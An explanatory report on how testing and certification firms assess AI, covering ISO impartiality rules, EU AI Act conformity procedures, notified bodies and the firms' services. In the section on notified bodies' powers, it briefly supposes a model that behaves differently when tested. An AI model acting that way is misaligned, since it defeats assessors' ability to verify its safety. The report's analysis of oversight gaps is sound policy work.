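# Testing and Inspection Companies in AI Assurance, and How Independent They Are

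## What testing, inspection and certification firms do

Testing, inspection and certification companies (testing firms, for short) charge a fee to check whether products, sites and organisations meet stated requirements. They examine lifts, toys, medical devices and factories. SGS, a Swiss company that describes itself as the world leader, reports having over 100,000 staff and over 2,500 laboratories and other premises (SGS, *TIC Council Highlights TIC Industry's Digital Shift in Strategy Paper*, 2026). Bureau Veritas of France and the German TÜV companies are also testing firms.

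Several of these firms now sell assessments of artificial intelligence. This work is part of AI assurance, which means checking claims about an AI system or its maker and reporting the result to others. Specialist AI evaluators, accounting and security firms, and public institutes also do this work. An assessor is any outside body that examines an AI system, model or company. The company under assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor, an old arrangement in the trade called the client-pays model. Much of the disagreement about which assessors should examine AI stems from this arrangement.

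### Testing, inspection and certification

Testing, inspection and certification are forms of conformity assessment, which means showing whether a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Someone has to write those requirements first, which is often the hard part for AI.

Testing means finding out one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes the trade's main rules, gives a blood test as an everyday example on its introductory page, *Conformity assessment*. The laboratory may report only a number and leave someone else to decide whether it is good enough.

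An inspector examines a thing and decides whether it meets requirements, using professional judgement if necessary. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of an inspector who weighs shampoo bottles from one production batch to check whether each holds 700 ml, give or take 20 ml.

Certification is a written statement by an outside body that something meets stated requirements. For example, a company might hire a certifier to audit its quality management system and, if it passes, receive a certificate that the system meets ISO 9001, the common standard for such systems. ISO writes these standards but does not issue certificates itself.

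In practice, testing, inspection and certification overlap. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), the standard for product certifiers, describes schemes in which the certifier tests a product, assesses the supplier's quality system, and later tests samples from the factory and the open market. Other schemes consist of one test of one specimen. Both kinds end in a certificate, so a buyer can learn little from the word "certificate" alone about how much checking the certifier did.

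ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the trade's vocabulary standard, classifies assessments by who does them. A first-party assessment is one by the provider of the thing being assessed, as when a toy maker tests its own toys. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the thing, such as a shop chain that checks its supplier. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the thing.

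Under these definitions, an outside consultant who works on a company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, so a contractor that attacks a developer's model under the developer's direction is not a third party. ISO also counts regulators who protect consumers among those with a user interest, so a public institute that tests AI models for the public's benefit would probably be a second party.

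ISO does not require anyone to hire a third party. Under its neutrality principle, a standard must be usable by first, second and third parties, as ANSI's *Conformity Assessment in ISO Standards* explains to committees that draft standards. Any requirement to use a third party comes from law or from customers.

### The chain of trust

Someone who doesn't know the firm that issued a certificate has no obvious reason to believe it. The industry addresses this with a chain of bodies, each of which has its work checked by another.

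Assessment starts with a standard or law that sets requirements. An assessor checks whether the thing being assessed meets them, and an accreditation body checks the assessor. Accreditation is formal recognition, by a national body, that an assessor is competent and impartial for a defined task. It covers only that task, so accreditation to audit quality management is not evidence that a firm can examine a language model. Each European Union country has a single accreditation body, which is a non-profit public authority (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, 2026). All four authors work for the German one.

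Where EU law requires an outside check, a public authority may designate an assessor as a notified body, which can then carry out the required assessments. The EU's AI Act requires a notified body for some AI systems and lets providers assess many others themselves. Accreditation is the preferred way for a candidate to prove its technical competence. Accreditation bodies in different countries vouch for one another. Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), which took over the work of two older organisations, has run their worldwide arrangement since 1 January 2026.

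Specialists divide the same chain into five numbered levels. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report on how to assess AI from the European standards organisations CEN-CENELEC, puts the rules for accreditation bodies at level 1 and the activities they accredit, such as testing and inspection, at level 2. Level 3 holds general rules for assessors, level 4 holds extra rules for particular fields, and level 5 holds the requirements for the thing being assessed. Most of the AI material has to go in level 4. One example is ISO/IEC 42006, which is for certifiers that audit how organisations manage AI and was still a draft when the report came out.

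In most cases, each organisation in the chain pays the one above it. Users of a standard normally have to buy it, and the newest one for inspectors (ISO, 2026) is 23 pages long and costs €149 before tax. The company being assessed pays the assessor, and the assessor pays the accreditation body. UKAS, the British accreditation body, calls the assessors it accredits "customers" in its *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. The authority that designates notified bodies is part of the state, so taxpayers fund it, apart from any fees it charges applicants.

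This list leaves out most of the people who rely on the certificate. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the standard for certifiers of management systems, lists five groups with an interest in certification: the certifier's clients, those clients' customers, governments, non-governmental organisations and the public. Only the clients pay for the service, and ISO calls their payment "a potential threat to impartiality" in the same standard.

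*Assessment of Impartiality* (2022), by Finland's accreditation body FINAS, describes an ordinary case. A building owner hires a firm to maintain its lifts under a contract that includes the periodic safety inspections. The maintenance firm picks the inspector, sets the dates and receives the records and the invoice. Yet part of the inspector's job is to judge whether the firm has followed the maintenance programme.

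FINAS thinks the bias could run in either direction. Overly strict findings would bring the maintenance firm more work, but under a fixed-price contract the firm would prefer that the inspector find no problems. To address this, FINAS would have the lift's owner sign the inspection agreement, receive the records and pay the invoice. The maintenance firm would get a copy of the records.

The remedy works because the owner and the maintenance firm are separate parties. When an AI developer orders an assessment of its own model, the same company built the model, maintains it and holds the assessment contract. Billing someone else would require a payer outside the transaction, such as an insurer, a large customer or the state.

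### The standards for assessors

The rules at level 3, and those for laboratories and inspectors, are part of the ISO/IEC 17000 series. Four of them come up often.

| Standard | Who follows it | What it asks, in a line |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Competence, impartiality and results that others can rely on |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Competence, consistent work and a defined degree of independence from the parties |
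| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Evaluation, review and a decision, with a mechanism to protect impartiality |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Competent audits and a documented analysis of every threat to impartiality |

None of the four standards is specific to AI, and two are changing. The new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 appeared in March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to move to it. The old edition divided them into type A (a third party), type B (a separate unit that inspects for its parent organisation) and type C (a unit that inspects for its parent and for outsiders). The new one has only "Type A" and "Type non-A". European co-operation for Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* presents this simplification as the main change. The revision of ISO/IEC 17065 had reached its final draft by August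 2026, when DIN, the German standards body, opened a public enquiry on it with *Conformity assessment* (2026).

The choice of standard affects which skills an assessor needs. For notified bodies that assess AI systems under the AI Act's own procedure, the European accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065 to ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to Jacobs and colleagues, this is because the procedure covers a system's technical documentation as well as the provider's quality management, and examining such documentation is product certification.

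### Threats to independence

ISO distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An independent assessor can still have a reason to be lenient with a client, and the rules for assessors mostly address such reasons. ISO lists four of them in ISO/IEC 17021-1 but does not claim that the list is complete.

Self-interest is the most obvious threat to independence. An assessor that earns a third of its income from one AI developer may hesitate to report a failed test. FINAS includes in this category the fear of losing a customer and pay that depends on the number or outcome of contracts.

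A self-review threat arises when assessors judge their own work. For example, a firm might write a hospital's procedure for monitoring a diagnostic model, then audit it a year later. One activity can raise more than one threat. Accredia (2016), the Italian accreditation body, classifies consultancy by a certifier as both a self-interest and a self-review threat.

Familiarity can make an evaluator less rigorous without any bad intent. After testing five models in a row from the same developer, an evaluator who has come to know and like the engineers may take their word that a safety filter works, when a newcomer would have tested it.

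Intimidation is open or hidden pressure. A developer could let an evaluator know that a harsh report would mean losing access to the next model. Threatening to withhold access is more effective in AI than in most other testing and inspection work, because a testing laboratory can buy a toaster in a shop but often cannot study an unreleased model without its developer's help.

Accountants recognize a fifth threat, advocacy, which ISO's list leaves out. *Exploring the IESBA Code* (IFAC, 2023), a guide to the profession's ethics code from the International Federation of Accountants, lists all five threats and defines advocacy as promoting a client's position to the point of compromising one's own objectivity. For example, an assessor that has told legislators that a client's chatbot is safe would find it awkward to fail the chatbot later.

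ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier to identify threats to its impartiality, document how it eliminates or minimises them, and record any remaining risk. Its top management then decides whether that risk is acceptable, after consulting a balanced set of interested parties. Some relationships rule out certification, such as when a wholly owned subsidiary applies to its parent. In other cases, the assessor is the first to judge its own impartiality. FINAS likewise treats the assessor's own risk assessment as the main starting point, so much depends on how closely the accreditation body checks it.

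### What an AI assessment may examine

ISO uses "object" for whatever a conformity assessment examines, which can be a product, process, design, set of data, claim, person or organisation. A statement that an outside firm has assessed a company's AI therefore means little unless the reader knows which object was assessed. AI assessments have four main objects, and a good result for one does not apply to the others.

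An assessor may examine an organisation's processes. Auditors read policies, interview staff and sample records to check whether the organisation manages its AI work as a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, for AI management systems, requires. An organisation that passes receives a management-system certificate, which covers how the organisation works, not how any one product performs. According to ISO, the certificate shows that the management system meets the requirements, is in effective use and can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives". The organisation writes that policy itself. ISO adds that audits cannot guarantee full conformity because they rely on sampling.

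A finished AI system with a specific use is closer to what testing firms have always handled. The use determines what to test. For software that looks for fractures on X-rays in an emergency department, a tester would check how many fractures it misses, in which patients, and what the doctor sees when the result is uncertain.

Before the present wave of AI, the testing and certification industry had already concluded that assessing software means examining how it is made as well as the product itself. According to CEN-CENELEC, notified bodies under Europe's older medical-device rules expected software makers to submit their whole quality system for assessment, because nobody can test software exhaustively. The current rules allow narrower routes, but no maker of software devices is known to take them.

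A general-purpose model has no single use that determines what to check. The same model may draft letters, write code and answer medical queries for millions of people, and its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. The most capable of these models are called frontier models. Testing in ISO's sense is still possible, because it requires only a procedure and a characteristic to measure, such as how often a model breaks into a practice computer network. Certification is harder, because somebody must first state what score is acceptable. Looking for dangerous behaviour that nobody has yet described is useful, but there is no stated requirement to certify against. The CEN-CENELEC report covers the testing of general-purpose models in less than a page.

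The widest object of assessment is a whole company. An assessor might ask whether a frontier lab (a company that develops frontier models) keeps its published safety promises, how well it guards its models against theft, who can overrule its safety staff, and what it does with models that it uses internally and never sells. A management-system audit covers some of this, within the certificate's scope. Inspection may be the nearest fit, because ISO's definitions allow the object to be an organisation and let an inspector use professional judgement to assess it against general requirements. But the inspector would still need stated requirements for the lab, and ISO/IEC 17020 only sets requirements for inspectors.

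## Who may assess AI under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for some AI systems and specifies who checks compliance. In seven of the eight areas of use on its high-risk list, the company that provides the system checks it. Outside assessors have a more secure role when AI is part of a product they already examine, such as a medical device.

A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment before sale or use. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III of the Act lists these uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I and need an outside check under those laws. Both groups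 face largely the same requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security.

Article 43 sets a procedure for each kind of system. The EU rewrote part of it in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the Act that shows the old and new wording together.

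### Internal control

No notified body takes part in internal control, the procedure in Annex VI. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It reviews its technical documentation to decide whether the system complies. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and applies the CE mark.

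Article 43 requires this procedure for every heading of Annex III except biometrics. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Its own staff would test whether the tool ranks older applicants below younger ones with the same experience. Unless a standard set a limit, they would also decide how large a gap was acceptable. The company could hire a testing firm to repeat the test, and its customers might value the report. But the report would not replace the company's own assessment, and the company could not choose a notified body's certificate instead.

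A provider has to repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI otherwise involves a single check of the quality management system, with no equivalent of the follow-up audits that a notified body carries out.

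The Commission may move any of these uses to assessment by a notified body without a new act of parliament. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, so a shortage of assessors is a lawful reason to let providers keep assessing themselves.

### Notified bodies and biometric systems

Biometrics is the only heading of Annex III under which a notified body may have a role. One example is a system that identifies people in airport camera footage by comparing their faces with a database. The provider's options for assessment depend on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. A system that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

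If the provider of the airport system has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, it can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. The Commission may write common specifications when the standards organisations fail to produce standards. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied only part of a standard, it must use a notified body. It must also use one for any part of a standard that the EU has cited with a restriction.

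The same camera system could therefore go from compulsory outside assessment to self-assessment on the day the EU cites a suitable standard, even though its risk to passengers would be the same. The reasoning is presumably that a detailed standard leaves a provider less room to be lenient with itself, but that depends on how detailed the standard turns out to be.

#### What the notified body may examine

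Under Annex VII, a notified body has two main things to approve: the provider's quality management system, which covers how the provider designs, tests and monitors its systems, and the technical documentation of the particular system. Where its task requires it, the body gets full access to the provider's training, validation and testing data sets, remotely if appropriate.

The notified body may ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It may request access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted every other reasonable way of checking conformity, and it must give reasons for the request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

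These powers are considerable on paper, but their order suits a system whose faults show up in documents and ordinary tests. An assessor who suspected that a model behaved differently when tested would have to show that testing from the outside had failed before looking inside the model.

If the training data fall short of the requirements, the body refuses the certificate and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. If the system passes, the body then audits the provider periodically. It can visit the places where the provider designs and tests its systems, and it can run additional tests. The provider must also submit to the body any change that might affect compliance.

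A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I system, and the body can extend it after a reassessment. If the body finds that the system no longer complies, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline.

#### Who chooses the body

The provider may choose any notified body whose designation covers its kind of system, and normally pays that body for the assessment. Two rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient one. The provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse or withdraw.

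As an exception, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions. For EU institutions, that authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

The omnibus adds another exception by making the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for some third-party assessments before sale. These include any that Article 43 requires for high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and can immediately withdraw it from a body that performs it inadequately.

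In this arrangement the provider applies to the Commission, which implies that the Commission, rather than the provider, chooses the assessor. The provider still pays the notified body directly, as in the client-pays model. This will affect few systems, because most systems of this kind need no third-party assessment and the rule for companies' own models excludes AI in Annex I products.

### AI inside regulated products

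For most AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. Annex I lists the product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, will get their own AI rules.

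Software that looks for fractures on X-rays is a Section A case. Under the EU's medical-device rules, it generally already needs assessment by a notified body. That body now has to check the AI requirements in the same assessment, so the manufacturer does not have to hire a second assessor for the AI. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, stresses that manufacturers will go through one integrated procedure.

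Some product laws, such as the toy safety directive, let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has applied harmonised standards. The omnibus keeps this option for products with high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Until those exist, manufacturers of such products cannot skip the check.

The new wording calls for an assessment of the quality management system in all Section A cases and refers to passages of Annex VII that were written with a notified body in mind. It does not specify who should apply those passages when a manufacturer lawfully uses no notified body.

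Cars fall under Section B, so a car maker does not take its emergency-braking AI through Article 43. Under vehicle law, a national approval authority decides whether a type of car may go on sale, relying on tests by technical services it has designated. The AI Act leaves equivalent AI requirements to future amendments of vehicle law, and Jacobs and colleagues found no timetable for them.

The omnibus also moved machinery into Section B, so a factory robot with an AI safety function will be assessed only under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

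### General-purpose models

A developer that offers a general-purpose model needs no certificate under Article 43 and no notified body. The Commission alone supervises whether the developer meets its duties under the Act. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may appoint independent experts to do evaluations for it, so an outside firm could get this work without being designated as a notified body.

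Different rules apply when someone builds a high-risk system on the model. If a recruitment company turns a chatbot model into a CV-screening tool, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must carry out internal control. For this it needs information that only the model's developer has, such as how the model behaves in testing. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer will supply. If the developer builds the screening tool itself, the AI Office supervises the tool, but the developer still assesses its own work.

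So the part of EU law that testing firms know best does not cover the frontier models that attract the most concern about catastrophic misuse. Any role the firms have under it would involve systems that other companies build.

### Why product-law procedures may miss AI risks

The AI Act uses assessment procedures from product law so that manufacturers avoid a second assessment, but these procedures vary widely. Jacobs and colleagues list in a table every procedure in the Section A laws and the products for which manufacturers may use it. They knew of no earlier overview that covered the whole Act.

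Most of these laws draw on a common set of procedures called modules, lettered A to H, some with variants. In module A, the manufacturer controls its own production. In module B, a notified body examines the design or a specimen of the product, and in module C the manufacturer makes sure that later units match it. In module H, a notified body approves the manufacturer's quality system and continues to audit it. Module H1 adds an examination of the design.

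Annex VII of the AI Act largely mirrors module H1, but among Section A products, the study found that module only for lifts and cableways. Gas boiler manufacturers may choose from four combinations of modules, all of which begin with module B. For protective equipment in the middle risk category, manufacturers combine modules B and C, and no outsider has to audit their quality systems.

The study argues that the lack of such audits is a problem for AI because a single examination reveals little about a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque. If a boiler's safety controller adjusts itself to each household, for example, an assessor may find nothing wrong with a specimen in spring, but controllers in thousands of homes may have drifted by winter. The study concludes that an assessor has to examine how the manufacturer handles unexpected behaviour, and keep doing so while the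 product is in use. It adds that user feedback can also make a system more biased over time, and that procedures designed to catch production faults might not detect this.

#### The omnibus and the missing audits

The original AI Act added only the document checks and tests of Annex VII to product-law assessments. A manufacturer using modules B and C could therefore sell a product with high-risk AI without any outside audit of its quality system. The Commission's first draft of the omnibus would have added that audit but removed the document checks and tests. Jacobs and colleagues warned that under module H an assessor could then approve the organisation without testing the AI system.

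The final omnibus, which the EU published a week after the study appeared, requires both. It applies Annex VII's provisions on the quality system, data access, further tests, the model and continuing surveillance. This answers the study's main objection to the procedures, at least where a notified body takes part.

#### Products that escape the high-risk class

Another valid objection is that AI in a Section A product counts as high-risk under the AI Act only if product law requires a third-party assessment. Legislators mostly wrote those laws without AI in mind, so a product that was fairly safe before a manufacturer added AI may still not count as high-risk afterwards. According to the Act's own preamble, product laws do not deal with AI-specific risks.

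The Machinery Regulation partly solved this by requiring outside assessment of safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. The requirement did not cover other AI, and most Section A laws have nothing comparable. Machinery has also since moved to Section B.

The clearest gap in the study concerns custom-made medical devices. A manufacturer might write software for a single patient, with output that guides a decision that could cause death. Medical-device law places such software in its highest risk class, but does not require a notified body to assess it because the device is custom-made and not implanted. The AI therefore falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class, and the manufacturer avoids both the Act's high-risk requirements and outside assessment. The study describes this gap as probably unintended by legislators and calls for an urgent correction. The omnibus amended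 the article that defines high-risk systems but did not close the gap.

Harmonised standards seemed to create a similar gap. If a manufacturer can avoid third-party assessment by applying them, one could argue that product law does not "require" a third party and that the AI is therefore not high-risk. The study rejects this reading because it would leave one paragraph of Article 43 with no purpose. The omnibus appears to support the study's view, since under its new wording such products can be high-risk and the manufacturer can still use the standards route.

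#### Accredited in-house bodies

Some modules allow an option between self-assessment and assessment by a notified body. In modules A1, A2, C1 and C2, the manufacturer can usually have an accredited in-house body supervise product tests. This body is a separate part of the manufacturer's organisation and must not help design or make the products it assesses.

These in-house bodies affect which AI counts as high-risk, though Jacobs and colleagues mention them only briefly. Modules A1 and A2 do not strictly require a third party because they allow an in-house body, so the researchers conclude that products using these modules fall outside the high-risk class. This conclusion seems doubtful for boats. According to the study's notes, the directive on recreational craft rules out in-house bodies for module A1, which would seem to leave a notified body as the only choice.

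The study is less critical of the assessors than of the procedures. It finds that the accreditation standards for notified bodies under product law also mostly suit AI. Where the preferred standard covers only management-system audits, the European accreditation bodies add a requirement for product knowledge.

This analysis of legal texts contains no evidence on how well any procedure catches faulty AI. The authors' employer, DAkkS, accredits assessors and so would benefit if they had a larger role. But readers can check the table against the laws, and the legislators' decision to require both the audit and the tests suggests that the concern about procedures was sound. The authors warn manufacturers that a CE mark does not protect them from liability if a product proves defective.

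### How an assessor becomes a notified body

An assessor applies to the notifying authority of the EU country where it is established. It describes the assessments it wants to perform and the types of AI it claims to understand, and attaches its accreditation certificate if it has one. An applicant without accreditation must supply other documents that prove its competence.

Accreditation also shortens the period for objections. Once the notifying authority has approved an applicant, it informs the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it is not. If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the designation is justified.

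The omnibus introduces codes that define what a body may assess. Eleven refer to product laws, eight to technologies, and three to biometric systems that identify people, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. A firm that wants to assess face recognition in video would need the code for remote identification and the one for AI that processes images and video. The technology codes are broad. One covers all generative AI, so a customer could not tell from it whether a notified body had experience with language models or only with image generators. Another covers agentic AI together with other emerging technologies.

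Under Article 31, applicants must also show they are independent of the providers they assess and do not offer consultancy that conflicts with that independence. They need permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI, and in most cases they need liability insurance. The European Commission plans to issue guidelines on the competences applicants need and on the designation procedure.

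#### Subcontractors and foreign assessors

A notified body may subcontract part of an assessment if the provider agrees. The subcontractor must meet the same requirements as the notified body. The notified body must inform its notifying authority, take full responsibility for the work, and have enough expertise of its own to judge it.

These rules would let a testing firm bring in a specialist AI evaluator. A traditional firm could audit the quality system while the specialist ran adversarial tests on the model. But the testing firm would have to understand the specialist's findings well enough to take responsibility for the certificate.

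Assessors from outside the EU can act as notified bodies only if their country has an agreement with the EU. They must also meet the same requirements as EU bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

#### Monitoring and withdrawal

The notifying authority monitors a body after designating it. The authority can demand all relevant documents, including those providers have submitted. If the body no longer meets the requirements or neglects its duties, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The Commission may also investigate, and can withdraw the designation itself if the member state does not act.

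A notified body that loses its designation must tell its clients within ten days. The authority that designated it must make it withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. Other certificates can stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The national authority can extend that period by up to a year in total. This protects providers from losing access to the market because of their notified body's failings, provided another one has the capacity to take them on.

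#### The German arrangement

Germany divides the job of designating AI assessors among several authorities. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, the authorities that already designate assessors under product laws will also designate them for AI in the products those laws cover, unless German lawmakers decide otherwise. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, designates assessors for radio equipment, so it will also do so for AI in radio equipment.

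DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, issues the accreditation certificates that assessors may attach when they apply to become notified bodies. Article 28 of the AI Act also allows a country to have its accreditation body assess and monitor applicants. Even then, the notifying authority would make the designation, so a DAkkS certificate alone does not make an assessor a notified body.

### Dates, standards and capacity

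The rules for designating notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, well before anyone needs a certificate. The omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements apply to high-risk systems under Annex III, such as CV screening and biometrics |
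| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under Section A product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements apply to high-risk AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Providers and users of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Systems on the market before the relevant date do not need an assessment unless their design changes significantly after it. A system qualifies if the provider sold at least one unit of the same type and model before that date. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without completing even internal control, provided it did not significantly change the design or intend the tool for public authorities.

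The harmonised standards were still unfinished when the legislators adopted the omnibus in July 2026. Jacobs and colleagues also described them as pending, and said it was still disputed whether technical standards can capture fundamental rights requirements. The omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards that would cover the AI Act and product laws together.

#### How many bodies there are

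Websites that follow the AI Act give conflicting numbers of notified bodies. Under the Act, the Commission must publish a list of these bodies and keep it up to date (European Commission, *Article 35*). A count from anywhere other than that list or a national authority's decision is not reliable enough to settle the number.

Some of the confusion probably comes from mixing up accreditation and designation. DEKRA, an established German testing firm, presents itself as the first laboratory accredited under the AI Act, for biometric systems. Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports that the accreditation came from the Dutch Accreditation Council. The accreditation is evidence that DEKRA has prepared for the work and passed an outside check of its competence. It does not show that a notifying authority has designated DEKRA, which it needs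 before it can issue certificates under Annex VII.

#### The warning from medical-device assessors

Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, told the Commission in 2025 that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the Act's application and delay new products (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). It expected unclear rules to lead developers to submit incomplete applications, which take longer to process. It also feared that detailed rules on staff qualifications would raise costs, and suggested compensating notified bodies.

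After negotiators agreed on the omnibus in 2026, Team-NB repeated the warning. It argued that designation could begin only once the EU and its member states had adopted the necessary implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years for authorities to designate the notified bodies and for those bodies to assess the devices. Team-NB thought this unlikely to work, partly because late standards make each assessment more complex. If Team-NB is right, few if any medical-device bodies held an AI Act designation in mid-2026.

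Team-NB represents firms that would benefit from easier designation and from compensation, so it has an interest in its forecast. The omnibus nevertheless adopts part of what Team-NB wanted. A body can submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law if the product law provides for this. Existing notified bodies under Section A laws can also assess compliance with the AI requirements before they are designated under the AI Act, provided that the authorities have already checked their independence and competence against certain parts of Article 31.

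It is uncertain how long this interim power lasts. The binding text requires these bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028 but sets no end date for the power. The non-binding preamble describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, the power would expire about six months before the requirements for medical devices apply. Manufacturers could use the interim power to get an early assessment, but a body still waiting for its designation in August 2028 might have to turn customers away.

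Biometric systems have an earlier deadline. They also have no such interim arrangement, because the power covers only AI in Section A products. If the EU has not cited suitable standards or adopted common specifications by 2 December 2027, a company that wants to sell a new face-recognition system to airports will need a notified body designated under the AI Act itself.

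## What the established firms sell and why they want to test AI

No company needs a notified body's certificate under the AI Act until the high-risk requirements begin to apply in December 2027. Testing firms already sell AI assessments, but almost all of these are voluntary. Clients buy them to prepare for the law or to show their own customers that an outsider has looked at the product.

### How the firms entered the market

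SGS entered AI assurance through an acquisition. According to SGS (2026), in December 2024 it bought CertX, which specializes in certifying AI, cybersecurity and functional safety (whether a control system still behaves safely when something goes wrong). It launched a line of services called DIGITAL TRUST in October 2025. In March 2026 it announced that it would offer CertX's services throughout its global network, to customers including makers of cars, robots and industrial machinery.

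Some of this work builds on the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which belongs to the chip company Nvidia. The lab checks whether carmakers and developers have safely combined their products with Nvidia's technology, and it is accredited by the American accreditation body ANAB. CertX joined the scheme in July 2025 and recognises the lab's inspection reports. SGS can use the lab's findings in its own assessments. Clients may therefore avoid paying for the same test twice, but some of the evidence then comes from a lab whose owner sells the technology being inspected.

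The German TÜV companies are separate firms that share a name and often compete. Five of them (TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen) founded a joint venture, TÜV AI.Lab, in October 2023. According to TÜV SÜD (2025), the lab's job is to turn the legal requirements for AI into measurable criteria and test methods. The lab also helps to develop AI standards, which gives its owners some influence over the rules they hope to assess against. Such influence is common in standards work, and there is a decent reason for it, since professional testers know which requirements are testable.

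TÜV AUSTRIA has been working since 2019 with Johannes Kepler University Linz, a software research centre in Hagenberg and a joint venture called TRUSTIFAI to develop a method for auditing and certifying machine learning, according to its *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*. The method covers systems in safety-critical settings and turns the AI Act's obligations into criteria that an auditor can test.

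Other established firms have taken smaller or narrower steps. Bureau Veritas has a partnership with Amazon. DEKRA already holds accreditation for biometric systems, for when a provider needs it. BSI, both Britain's national standards body and a certifier, audits companies against ISO/IEC 42001. DNV of Norway, best known for classifying ships, published its own recommended practice for AI-enabled systems in 2023. UL Solutions, which grew out of an American laboratory that tested electrical goods for fire insurers, assesses AI built into products.

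### What the client receives

The company from the previous section, which sells a tool for ranking job applicants, could start with the AI Act Risk Navigator, a free online questionnaire from TÜV AI.Lab that sorts a system into one of the Act's risk classes. It would learn that its tool is high-risk. TÜV SÜD would then sell it staff training and a gap assessment, which compares the company's current state with what the Act requires. The company would end up with better-informed staff and a list of things to fix, but neither is evidence it could show a customer.

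The next step up is an attestation. TÜV SÜD reviews the product's technical documentation and confirms that the product meets "some or all" of the Act's general technical requirements, so a customer has to read the attestation to find out which ones. The attestation does not replace the declaration of conformity or entitle the product's maker to apply the CE mark.

TÜV SÜD's announcement of this service could mislead the company in the example. In it, TÜV SÜD tells manufacturers that a notified body must verify the conformity of AI products in higher risk classes, but a tool that ranks job applicants goes through internal control instead. A manager who read only the announcement might buy the attestation to prepare for an outside check that the tool does not have to undergo.

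Several firms also sell penetration tests, in which a tester tries to break into a system with the owner's permission. For AI systems, TÜV SÜD begins with a meeting to set goals, gathers information, carries out the attack, analyses the results and discusses them with the client. It uses public catalogues of known weaknesses and attack methods, including a list of the ten main risks for language models from OWASP, a software security foundation. TÜV Rheinland also sells security tests of language models, and TÜV NORD presented plans for its own language-model tests at an annual press conference, according to heise online's *TÜV Nord develops test methods for AI and LLMs*. Such tests can uncover faults that no document would reveal, but the findings go to the client, who can decide whether anyone else sees them.

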